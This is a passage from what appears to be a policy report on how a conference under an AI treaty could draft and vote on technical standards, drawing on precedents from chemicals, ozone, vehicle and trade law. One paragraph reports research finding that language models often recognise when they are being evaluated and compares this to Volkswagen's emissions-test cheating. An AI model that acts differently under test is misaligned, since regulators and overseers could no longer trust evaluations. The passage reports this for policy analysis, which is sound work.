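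Advisory opinions do not themselves bind states, according to DLA Piper's *The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change and implications for COP30* (2025), but the law firm expected this one's unanimity and scope to add to its influence. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), a resolution adopted the month after the opinion, was more cautious, holding that lawyers can identify the effects of conference decisions only case by case. The resolution covers only environmental agreements and leaves open whether the same principles apply elsewhere. Conclusion 11 is not limited to environmental agreements, but it excludes conferences that act as organs of an international organisation, as the chemical weapons conference does. If an AI treaty created an agency, the agency's own rules would matter more.

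A decision binds the parties if the treaty makes it binding or obliges them to act in accordance with it. Without such a clause, a decision on which all the parties agree in substance affects how the treaty must be interpreted, but it cannot safely add an obligation that the treaty's text does not support. Any other decision is usually a recommendation, which a party should consider in good faith but may decline to follow.

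An AI treaty might require parties to ensure that developers "adequately assess" catastrophic risk, but give the conference power only to review progress. The conference could then decide by consensus that an adequate assessment includes a particular hacking test for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

No clause makes that decision binding. The hacking test has a fair chance of counting as interpretation, because "adequately" has to be given some meaning and the test gives it one. If every party meant to settle the word's meaning and then required the test domestically, a tribunal would have to give the decision weight, and a government that later dropped the test would struggle to defend itself. The 10²⁶ figure is harder to derive from the text, because nothing in "adequately assess" points to that number. A tribunal could well regard it as a new rule that needs an amendment.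 If one of the leading AI states had joined the consensus while recording that it did not accept the test, there would be no subsequent agreement, and the decision would carry the least weight against that state, which it was most meant to influence.

Guidance from an independent technical body would have even less force by itself. Under Conclusion 13, a party's silence about an expert body's interpretation is not presumed to be acceptance. If negotiators want governments to use the body's tasks and forms, they have to put that duty in the treaty.

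### A conference decision in an American court

A decision that binds the United States internationally may not be enforceable inside the country. The leading case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses the parties accepted as critical. They did this by adjustment, a change to existing controls that needs no ratification.

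The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, but at an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 they allowed 8,942 tonnes for critical uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Under the parties' decisions, governments were also supposed to permit new production only where stocks were insufficient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the year's entire allowance. It also let non-critical users draw on the stocks.

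The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to grant exemptions only to the extent that they were consistent with the Protocol, and the NRDC argued that the Protocol included the parties' decisions.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Randolph, who wrote the opinion, wanted to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated law-making to an international body or authorised changes to a treaty without the president's signature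 and the Senate's approval. He found it more plausible that Congress and the treaty had created an ongoing political commitment.

Randolph also noted that the Protocol left the parties to agree later on the conditions for critical uses, and courts do not usually enforce an agreement to agree. He imagined that the United States had ratified a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and that representatives of the three countries then agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He wrote that nobody would say the speed limit had become United States law.

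The ruling is narrower than the speed-limit example suggests. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments, and both sides accepted that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. The court therefore did not decide whether Congress may accept a conference's future changes in advance. Judge Edwards, concurring, stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting ambiguous words. A court might look more favorably on a decision explaining what "adequately assess" means.

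Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary published the week after the ruling, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. The International Law Commission later rejected the idea that a conference's decisions are necessarily only political commitments whenever the treaty gives it no power to bind. The Commission's and the court's positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission was concerned with what states owe one another, and the court with what a private group could enforce against a federal agency. The United States could have broken a commitment to the other parties without violating any law that an American judge would apply. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that those parties had never used the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

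A new conference standard would not by itself change an American AI developer's legal duties, and a campaign group probably could not sue to enforce it. The developer would have to comply once Congress put the standard in a statute, an agency with the necessary authority adopted it as a regulation, or a government customer wrote it into a contract.

Congress could also copy the ozone legislation and accept future adjustments to a compute threshold in advance. This would be the fastest route, but also the most exposed to Randolph's constitutional objection. Requiring an agency to consider each new standard and issue its own rule by a deadline would be safer but slower. Even with a statute already in place, the EPA took about nine months to turn the March 2004 decision into a final rule.

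### Why the EU route runs through the AI Act

In its declaration under the Council of Europe convention, the EU chose in advance to apply the treaty to private actors through the AI Act, adding that other EU law may contribute. The declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Norway did not name a statute in its declaration.

The AI Act applies directly in every member state and to foreign developers that sell there, so a company can find its duties in a law that regulators already enforce. But the declaration does not give the conference power to regulate companies. If the conference recommended a stricter hacking test, companies would have no new duties until the EU changed the Act or the rules made under it. The EU could make some of these changes quickly, since the European Commission can already change the Act's compute threshold.

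European judges have also been more willing than the D.C. Circuit to apply the decisions of treaty bodies. In the 1990 Sevince case, which concerned a Turkish worker in the Netherlands, the European Court of Justice held that decisions of the council set up under an association agreement with Turkey were part of Community law, and that individuals could rely on them in national courts if they were sufficiently clear and unconditional. But the association council could make binding decisions. The Council of Europe's AI conference will only be able to make recommendations, so a developer in Europe is unlikely to face a claim based on the conference's decisions alone.

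### Adopting a standard that another body maintains

A treaty or statute can also refer to a standard that someone else writes, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. It can refer to one fixed version or to whatever version is current. American ozone law uses both methods. The Clean Air Act counts the parties' adjustments as part of the Montreal Protocol, but when Congress ordered the methyl bromide phase-out, it tied the schedule to the Protocol as in effect on 21 October 1998. A fixed reference lets the legislature see exactly what it is adopting, but it goes out of date. An open reference gives whoever writes the next version control over the rule. American agencies can generally incorporate only a specific edition into their regulations, so they would have to issue another rule to adopt each new version of an AI test.

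The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses an open reference for food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, writes voluntary standards on matters such as pesticide residues. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, requires members to base their measures on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the source for food. A measure that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A country may be stricter if it has a scientific justification. Codex standards remain formally voluntary, but a government that departs from them may have to defend itself in a trade dispute.

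That happened to the European Community over hormones in beef. In July 1995 Codex adopted limits for growth hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban on hormone-treated meat. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that "based on" does not mean "conform to", so the Community was free to choose a higher level of protection. But it also ruled that the Community had not supported its ban with a proper risk assessment. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by $116.8 million a year.

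An AI treaty could use the same presumption for capability tests. It could presume that a party meets its duty to test if the party requires the current methods of a named body, such as a network of national AI safety institutes. A party could use another method if it showed that the alternative was at least as demanding. The conference would not need to vote each time the body revised its methods. But the presumption would be less useful than in trade unless the treaty had a way to decide whether a government's alternative was demanding enough.

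Critics object that open references let unelected bodies make law. In the hormone vote, for example, a few delegations at a meeting on food standards could have altered the European Community's legal position by changing their minds. An AI body would add a conflict of interest, because many of the people who understand the tests best work for the companies that have to pass them.

Defenders can reply that a legislature chose to make the reference and can withdraw it, and that governments send the delegates who vote at Codex. In *From Consent to Consultation*, Krisch (2013) found that representation and consultation partly make up for the weaker role of consent in international rule-making. But he also found that states are turning to informal and more exclusive groups because these act faster. A council of the United States and China that set thresholds for everyone would be an extreme case,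 and the defenders' reply would be weak for countries with no seat on it. The reply is stronger for a body that admits every party and consults on its drafts, though even that body could consult the public only on the methods of its AI tests, not the tasks.

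## Preparing a standard: proposals, experts and drafting

A conference with the power to change an annex still needs a text to vote on. Delegates who meet for a week or two cannot work out how to count training compute or how hard a hacking test should be, so most treaties give this kind of technical work to a smaller group of specialists beforehand. The result then depends largely on who may propose a change, who can stop it early and whose evidence the drafters see. The Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals sends every proposal to a committee of experts. The UN's forum for vehicle rules lets governments and manufacturers draft together, and in June 2026 it produced the first worldwide regulation on driverless cars.

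### Four years for one pesticide

The Stockholm Convention has 186 parties and restricts chemicals that last for years, travel long distances, build up in living tissue and cause harm. Governments from the five UN regional groups nominate the 31 members of its review committee. According to the convention's *Overview and Mandate*, any party may propose a chemical, and the secretariat checks only that the proposal contains the required information.

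The committee first screens the chemical against criteria set in the treaty. If the chemical meets them, the committee writes a risk profile on whether it is likely to do significant harm far from its source. It then writes a risk management evaluation, which covers alternatives and the economic effects of a ban. Parties and observers send evidence for both documents. Finally, the committee recommends whether the conference should act.

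Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can damage children's developing brains, took about four years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The EU proposes listing chlorpyrifos |
| January 2022 | The committee agrees that it meets the screening criteria |
| September 2022 | The committee defers the risk profile because some members question how severe the harm is |
| October 2023 | The committee adopts the risk profile |
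| September 2024 | The committee adopts the management evaluation and recommends a ban with exemptions |
| May 2025 | The conference lists the chemical, with more exemptions than the committee recommended |

The 2024 meeting shows how experts and governments mix at this stage. By then 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos, and seven members wanted a complete ban, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). China's member asked for a "balanced approach", and a Chinese observer said alternatives cost three to four times as much as chlorpyrifos. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, insisted that exemptions needed a scientific basis and cited China's written submissions as an example of the information required. Kenya's member asked how countries without the capacity could supply such information. Sierra Leone's member wanted an exemption for maize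 but was still waiting for details from his ministry, and Cameroon's member wanted one for cotton, but neither exemption was granted.

An AI committee would probably have the same imbalance, because countries without their own testing institutes could describe their concerns but not submit measurements.

The conference has generally followed the committee's advice on which chemicals to list. By September 2024 it had listed all 22 the committee had recommended, and it added three more the following May. It followed the committee less closely on exemptions. At the committee's next meeting, Finland's member explained that some governments had looked into their own uses only after the committee had finished, and that sectors such as defence had not supplied information, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). The International Pollutants Elimination Network,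 a campaign group, complained that governments had added exemptions "just in case". A conference setting AI standards could expect similar requests for exemptions, especially for military or intelligence systems whose details no government would show to a committee.

The same 2025 meeting also failed to agree on a family of brominated dioxins. The family has up to 4,200 possible variants, but data exist on far fewer, so the drafters inferred the toxicity of some from similar chlorinated compounds that are better studied. Many members accepted this, but those from India, China and the Maldives did not find the evidence convincing, and the committee postponed its decision to September 2026. Under the Convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal, but members still disagreed about how much evidence was enough. AI regulators would often have to make similar inferences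 about a new model from tests of an older one that resembles it.

The schedule is the main obstacle to copying this process for AI. Three stages at yearly meetings take at least two years, and then the proposal waits for the conference, which meets every second year. Chlorpyrifos took three years and four months from screening to listing. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost fortyfold in that time. Some chemicals have taken much longer. The committee began a risk profile of short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2006 and recommended listing them in 2016.

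The stages do not require yearly meetings, though. An AI committee that met every three months could complete three stages in six months, provided the evidence existed. Letting the technical body start a review itself would also help. Under the Stockholm Convention, a government has to make the proposal, and the governments that know most about a new AI danger may be those whose companies created it.

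Writing the screening criteria into the treaty also seems worth copying, because AI proposals differ widely. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed compute thresholds for an international agreement ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers would also count a model's parameters, its training data or its expected capabilities. Without agreed criteria, a committee could spend its first years arguing about which measure to use.

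### Writing the rules for driverless cars

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is a closer precedent, because an automated driving system is software, much of it built with machine learning, and its maker can keep changing it after sale. The forum administers a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards, under which a committee of all the parties adopts regulations. That committee is in effect a conference of the parties, and it meets several times a year.

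Most of the drafting happens two levels below it, in informal working groups where manufacturers and campaigners work with government experts. A standing working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, reviews the text and decides whether it is ready, and only governments vote at the end.

WP.29 approved a framework document on automated vehicles in 2019. According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, one working group then took on the safety requirements, another took on the methods for testing them, and both had produced guidelines by March 2022. In 2024 a single group took over drafting a binding regulation. GRVA adopted its draft in January 2026 with some passages still in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not settled.

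The last months of drafting were untidy, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In May, GRVA's experts discovered that the group had left out the contents of a working paper that everyone had agreed on, and they had to add them. Sentient Futures, an animal advocacy organisation, asked the experts to count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the question was moved to a July meeting so that it would not delay the vote.

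The parties voted on 24 June 2026. They had taken seven years to get from general principles to a regulation, but only about two of those years were spent writing it. Governments spent most of the rest working out what a safe automated car was. AI regulators have done some of this preparatory work, but much less for frontier models than was done for cars.

The regulation contains few fixed tests. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer has to run an audited safety management system, show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring them on the road, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, supported by simulations, track tests and trials in traffic. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because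 a manufacturer can improve its methods without waiting for the parties to amend a test. But two competent authorities can disagree about the same safety case, so the separate document on guidance and interpretation that the forum is writing will probably matter a great deal.

### Votes, objections and mutual recognition

The agreement's current text, published by the United Nations (2016), requires at least half of all parties to be present and four-fifths of those present and voting to approve a new regulation. The agreement has 62 parties, so 31 make a quorum and 25 votes could be enough. The voting threshold used to be two-thirds, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'*. More than half of the parties took part in June and approved the regulation unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted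 for self-driving cars*.

After the vote, the UN Secretary-General notified the parties of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13) object, and it enters into force on the day of adoption (United Nations, 2026). The EU casts its member states' votes together and could raise 13 objections alone, although it supported the text. UN News expected the regulation to be in force about a month after the vote, but the objection period runs to the end of January 2027, and the regulation was still a draft in early December 2026.

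A party can also decline to apply a regulation, or stop applying it after a year's notice. Parties that apply one benefit from mutual recognition. If the German authority approves a type of vehicle under a UN regulation, every other party applying that regulation must allow it onto the market without further tests. Manufacturers want common rules because each approval opens dozens of markets, and a government that stays out makes exporting harder for its own industry.

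An AI treaty could offer developers the same bargain. A company that passed the capability test in one country would not have to repeat it in others, which would help considerably if the test took weeks and required access to an unreleased model. Governments have struggled to find reasons for developers to want an AI treaty, and this is one of the better ones.

Companies may seek approval from the most lenient authority, though the 1958 agreement offers some protection against this. A party that finds approved vehicles breaking the technical rules informs the authority that approved them, and may ban their sale in the meantime. If the manufacturer has not fixed the problem within three months, or six at most if nobody objects to an extension, the authority must withdraw its approval. Three months is a long time for an AI model that millions of people can already use, and no authority can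 recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. For open models, recognition of another party's approval would have to come with a joint check before release.

A party may also approve a vehicle that uses technology the drafters did not foresee and is incompatible with an existing regulation, if four-fifths of the parties voting authorise it. AI standards will need a similar procedure, since a test for today's chatbots may make no sense for a different kind of system.

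The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that adopted the same requirements on the same day under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The drafters could therefore include the largest car markets without first settling whether public authorities must approve vehicles, as in Europe, or manufacturers certify their own, as in the United States. The forum also passed 92 amendments to adapt older vehicle regulations to driverless cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). AI negotiators could likewise attach one technical text to two treaties if the leading AI states would accept the test but not foreign approvals.

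### The experts an AI conference could call on

Three international bodies already do part of this work for AI, but none of them could turn a government's proposal into a text ready for a vote.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned about the pace of the technology in June, has 40 members serving in a personal capacity. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises existing research in a yearly report, and its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its mandate excludes military uses. The panel could help a conference decide whether a danger is real, much as the chemicals committee does in a risk profile, but it does not design tests.

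The government institutes that test advanced models also design the tests. In November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network has run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second, in February 2025, examined testing across languages further. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools.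 Institutes from nine members, not including the United States, looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, but they concentrated on problems with the testing methods and drew few conclusions about the models. These exercises are AI's closest equivalent to the vehicle forum's working groups, but they have no deadline, no formal procedure for comments and no treaty that would use their results.

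Formal standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, which makes it unusual among groups working on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can be certified under it without anyone measuring whether its models can help make a weapon. An ISO standard typically takes up to three years to write, with several rounds of drafts and comments, and national bodies then review it at least every five years. That pace would be acceptable for the vocabulary of an incident report but too slow for a capability test.

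A conference could have the panel assess the evidence, the institutes build and try out the tests, and SC 42 maintain the definitions. It would still need a small committee of its own to receive proposals, set deadlines and write the final text. Otherwise each body could wait for the others, and no one would be responsible for the delay.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act depends heavily on standards that someone else has to write. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but describes many of these duties in general terms. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

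In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It wanted them by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to prepare before the main duties for high-risk AI systems applied on 2 August 2026. The first draft opened for public comment on 30 October 2025, six months after the full set was due. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, after the duties were due to apply.

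In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties because the standards were missing. Under its first plan, the duties would start once the standards were available, or on a final date if they were not. The legislators preferred fixed dates, and the resulting amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

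The late standards were only one of the reasons. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year pause, and many governments already wanted lighter rules. But the delay let them argue that it was unfair to punish companies for not meeting standards that did not exist, and supporters of the Act found this hard to answer.

Linking a duty to an unfinished standard also gives opponents of the duty a reason to draft slowly. Under the AI Act, the Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver, but it chose to postpone the duties instead. An AI treaty could make the fallback automatic. If the committee had not agreed on a test by a set date, the institutes' current method would apply until it did.

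Drafting can go faster when fewer people have to agree. For general-purpose models, which the late standards do not cover, the EU appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. They began in September 2024, took comments from about a thousand participants and published the code in July 2025, ten weeks late. One trade-off was legal force, since signing the code is voluntary. The code also leaves developers to choose most of the tests, which a treaty annex would have to settle.

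### Why two laboratories can get different scores

Tests of AI models are less stable than crash tests, which give roughly the same result wherever they are run. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers regard AI testing as an immature science, or even an art. A model's score can change considerably if testers reword the instructions or give the model a web browser, more time or better software for planning its work.

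The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model passes. If a model has a probability p of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that breaks into a test network 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. One laboratory could therefore correctly report that the model usually fails, and another that it nearly always succeeds. For a standard on hacking, the higher figure is probably more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying.

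Chance also affects test results. If a model solves half the tasks in a 40-task test, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the model could be on either side of a 60 per cent limit. A test with 400 tasks would cut the margin to about 5 points, but someone has to write the tasks, keep them secret and replace any that leak. An annex should therefore also fix the number of tasks and say whether results too close to the limit to be certain are decided in the developer's favour.

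Even a precise score can be hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can will not necessarily help a novice build a weapon. He suggests starting with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and then designing cheaper tests that approximate it. Miotti and Wasil, who proposed the compute cap, would instead require developers to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. The drafters would then not have to foresee every danger. But the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so few advanced models could pass if governments applied the rule strictly.

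A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort a thousand transcripts into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models did better when the transcripts showed an AI agent at work, the setting that matters most for tests of hacking ability. Leading models have become much more capable since then, so a standard should assume that they can often recognise a test.

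Vehicle regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which makes the cause harder to find and the developer harder to blame. The remedy is still similar, because an AI standard could compare a model's test results with its behaviour in use, much as the driverless-car regulation relies heavily on monitoring after release.

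### Paying for expertise and controlling its influence

Regimes that mainly write rules cost far less to run than those that inspect. The secretariat of the Montreal Protocol has around 20 staff and a budget of about $6 million a year, because governments and companies pay the experts who sit on its panels. Among the regimes that inspect, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million.

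An AI conference would fall between them even if it never inspected anyone, since it would have to build tests, run them on large models and keep the tasks secure. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has had about £66 million a year, close to the whole budget of the chemical weapons organisation. Sharing the work among national institutes would save money but make the conference depend on the few countries with strong ones.

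Salaries make the experts' conflict of interest harder to avoid, because AI companies pay experienced researchers several times what an international organisation can offer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the committee writing Europe's AI standards came from companies or consultancies. A company can benefit from having experts on the committee without falsifying anything, for example by proposing a test its models already pass or by delaying the standard with a request for another round of comments.

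Developers reply that only they have the necessary knowledge. They have trained the largest models and know which methods reveal hidden capabilities, and outsiders often depend on them for access. The chemicals committee's experience partly supports them. When industry sectors stayed away, the committee missed uses of the chemicals that governments then raised at the conference, where nobody had time to examine them. Keeping companies out of the drafting could just move their influence to a later, less visible stage.

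The reply is weaker than it was a few years ago, because government institutes now test leading models themselves. It is also a better argument for consulting developers than for letting them decide. The Council of Europe admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry to the negotiations on its AI convention, but only as observers. In 2024 the chemicals committee had 30 members present and 110 observers, who could speak and submit data but not vote. The Stockholm Convention publishes the committee's rules on conflicts of interest and its code of practice for confidential information.

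The Montreal Protocol goes further and seats industry experts on the panels that assess substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. This worked fairly well, partly because companies had opposing interests, and a firm selling a substitute wanted to show that it was effective. Opposing interests are less common in AI. Security firms and independent testers may gain from strict standards, but the leading developers mostly share an interest in tests that do not delay a release. An AI committee could take evidence from all of them, publish who proposed each change, and leave the pass mark and the secret test tasks to people with no stake in the result.

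## Voting on a standard

When delegates decide whether to adopt the experts' draft standard, the treaty's decision rule determines how many of them it takes to block it. Negotiators find this rule hard to agree on because every government can foresee a vote it would lose. Some treaties have operated for decades without settling the rule.

### From consensus to a council of two

Under consensus, the chair declares a proposal adopted if no party maintains an objection. The parties don't vote, so a government that dislikes the proposal can let it pass without endorsing it. Cautious states are more willing to join a treaty that requires consensus, and they have less excuse for ignoring a decision they could have blocked. But one determined government can block a proposal that all the others support.

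Majority voting removes that power. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) compares the rules in many agreements. In the World Health Organization, a simple majority settles ordinary questions, and two-thirds settles important ones such as adopting a new convention. Members who abstain count as not voting, so a two-thirds majority can be less than half of those present. If 60 members attend and 30 abstain, 20 votes are enough.

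A simple majority suits choices that no government would leave a treaty over, such as the layout of an incident form. For more burdensome rules, governments usually want a larger majority, called a qualified majority. The chemical weapons conference tries for consensus first. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to look for a compromise. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. In December 2021 the conference used this rule to declare, by 85 votes to 10, that the treaty does not allow police to spray drugs that act on the central nervous system.

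A double majority requires a proposal to win in two groups at once, so neither group can outvote the other. Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment that fails to reach consensus needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The original 1987 rule instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. An AI treaty could adapt the 1987 rule by counting computing power, but the United States hosts so much that it could probably block any proposal alone.

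Negotiators can also give named states a veto. Any amendment to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including the three original ones (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union). In January 1991 the parties met to consider extending the ban to underground tests, but the amendment failed because the United States and the United Kingdom opposed it. The council that Scher and colleagues propose goes furthest, because only the United States and China vote and each has a veto.

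### Sixty states vote on a threshold

Suppose an AI treaty has 60 parties, and its committee proposes lowering the threshold above which developers must notify their government of a training run from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten parties host developers capable of training runs above the proposed threshold. Four of these hosts vote in favour, five vote against and one abstains. Of the other 50 parties, 34 vote in favour, 8 vote against and 8 abstain. The totals are 38 in favour, 13 against and 9 abstaining. The United States votes against because its companies train most of the models affected, and China votes in favour.

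| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No sustained objection | Fails, if even one of the 13 opponents persists |
| Simple majority of those voting | 26 of 51 | Passes with 38 |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 34 of 51 | Passes with 38 |
| Three-quarters of those voting | 39 of 51 | Fails by one vote |
| Two-thirds of all parties | 40 of 60 | Fails by two votes |
| Double majority | 34 of 51, and 5 of the 9 hosts voting | Fails, because only 4 hosts agree |
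| Two-member council | The United States and China | Fails on the American veto |

If one host other than the United States switched its vote from no to yes, the proposal would reach both three-quarters of those voting and a double majority. It would still be one vote short of two-thirds of all parties, because under that rule the nine abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

The EU could matter more than any single host. It often casts its members' votes together, up to 27 of them, as it does in the vehicle forum. Schouten and colleagues point out that it can do so even if those states send nobody. If 27 of the 38 votes in favour came from the EU and it abstained instead, the proposal would lose by 11 votes to 13. Other governments resent this bloc voting, and it was contentious in the recent negotiations on a pandemic agreement.

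Governments would also behave differently under each rule. An opponent that can be outvoted has a reason to offer a compromise figure before the vote, perhaps 7 × 10²⁵, while one with a veto can wait. If the United States and China agreed on a figure, the council could adopt it the same day, whatever the other 58 parties thought.

### Twenty years of asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 parties, requires exporters of listed chemicals to respect the importing country's decision on whether to accept them, and gives that country information to help it decide. It does not ban any chemicals. The conference can add a chemical to the list only by consensus. In 2006 it agreed that chrysotile, or white asbestos, which causes cancer, met all the criteria for listing, but chrysotile is still not listed.

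| Conference | Countries reported as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2019 | Cuba, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia, Zimbabwe |

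The names of the 2011 objectors come from Insurance Journal (2011), whose list may be incomplete, and those of the 2017 objectors from Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. The International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile", a pro-asbestos group, thanked the ten objectors of 2019 in *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019). Only Kyrgyzstan is on all five lists. Canada gave up its opposition in 2012, and Iran spoke in favour of listing in 2025, but under consensus any remaining objector can still block the listing.

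At the latest conference, in Geneva, more than thirty delegations supported listing chrysotile, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 May 2025* (2025). Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. India, Laos and Belarus cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence, which may be why Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) counts six opponents instead of seven. The conference postponed the matter to its next meeting, provisionally scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

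Although the rule only concerns information, the two-decade fight over it is partly about trade. According to the draft report of the meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), Brazil's delegate explained that private certification schemes automatically ban listed pesticides, so listing can reduce exporters' sales. Supporters of listing cited a study that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. An AI threshold that only triggers a notification could meet the same resistance if insurers or customers began treating every notified model as dangerous.

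The Stockholm Convention is a useful comparison because its conference meets alongside the Rotterdam Convention's, with many of the same delegates. If consensus fails, the Stockholm conference can list a new chemical by a three-quarters vote. It first did so in 2015, when it listed the wood preservative pentachlorophenol by 94 votes to 2. In May 2025, the Stockholm conference banned chlorpyrifos with exemptions, while the Rotterdam conference could not agree even to list it. The two treaties differ in other ways, but the possibility of a vote probably makes objectors more willing to settle for an exemption.

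### The attempt to get around the veto

In May 2023 Switzerland and other governments proposed a second list under the Rotterdam Convention for chemicals that the conference had failed to add to the first. Three-quarters of the parties voting could add a chemical to it, and the rules would apply only to countries that ratified the change (Rotterdam Convention, 2023). Countries that opposed listing asbestos could therefore have avoided the rules by not ratifying.

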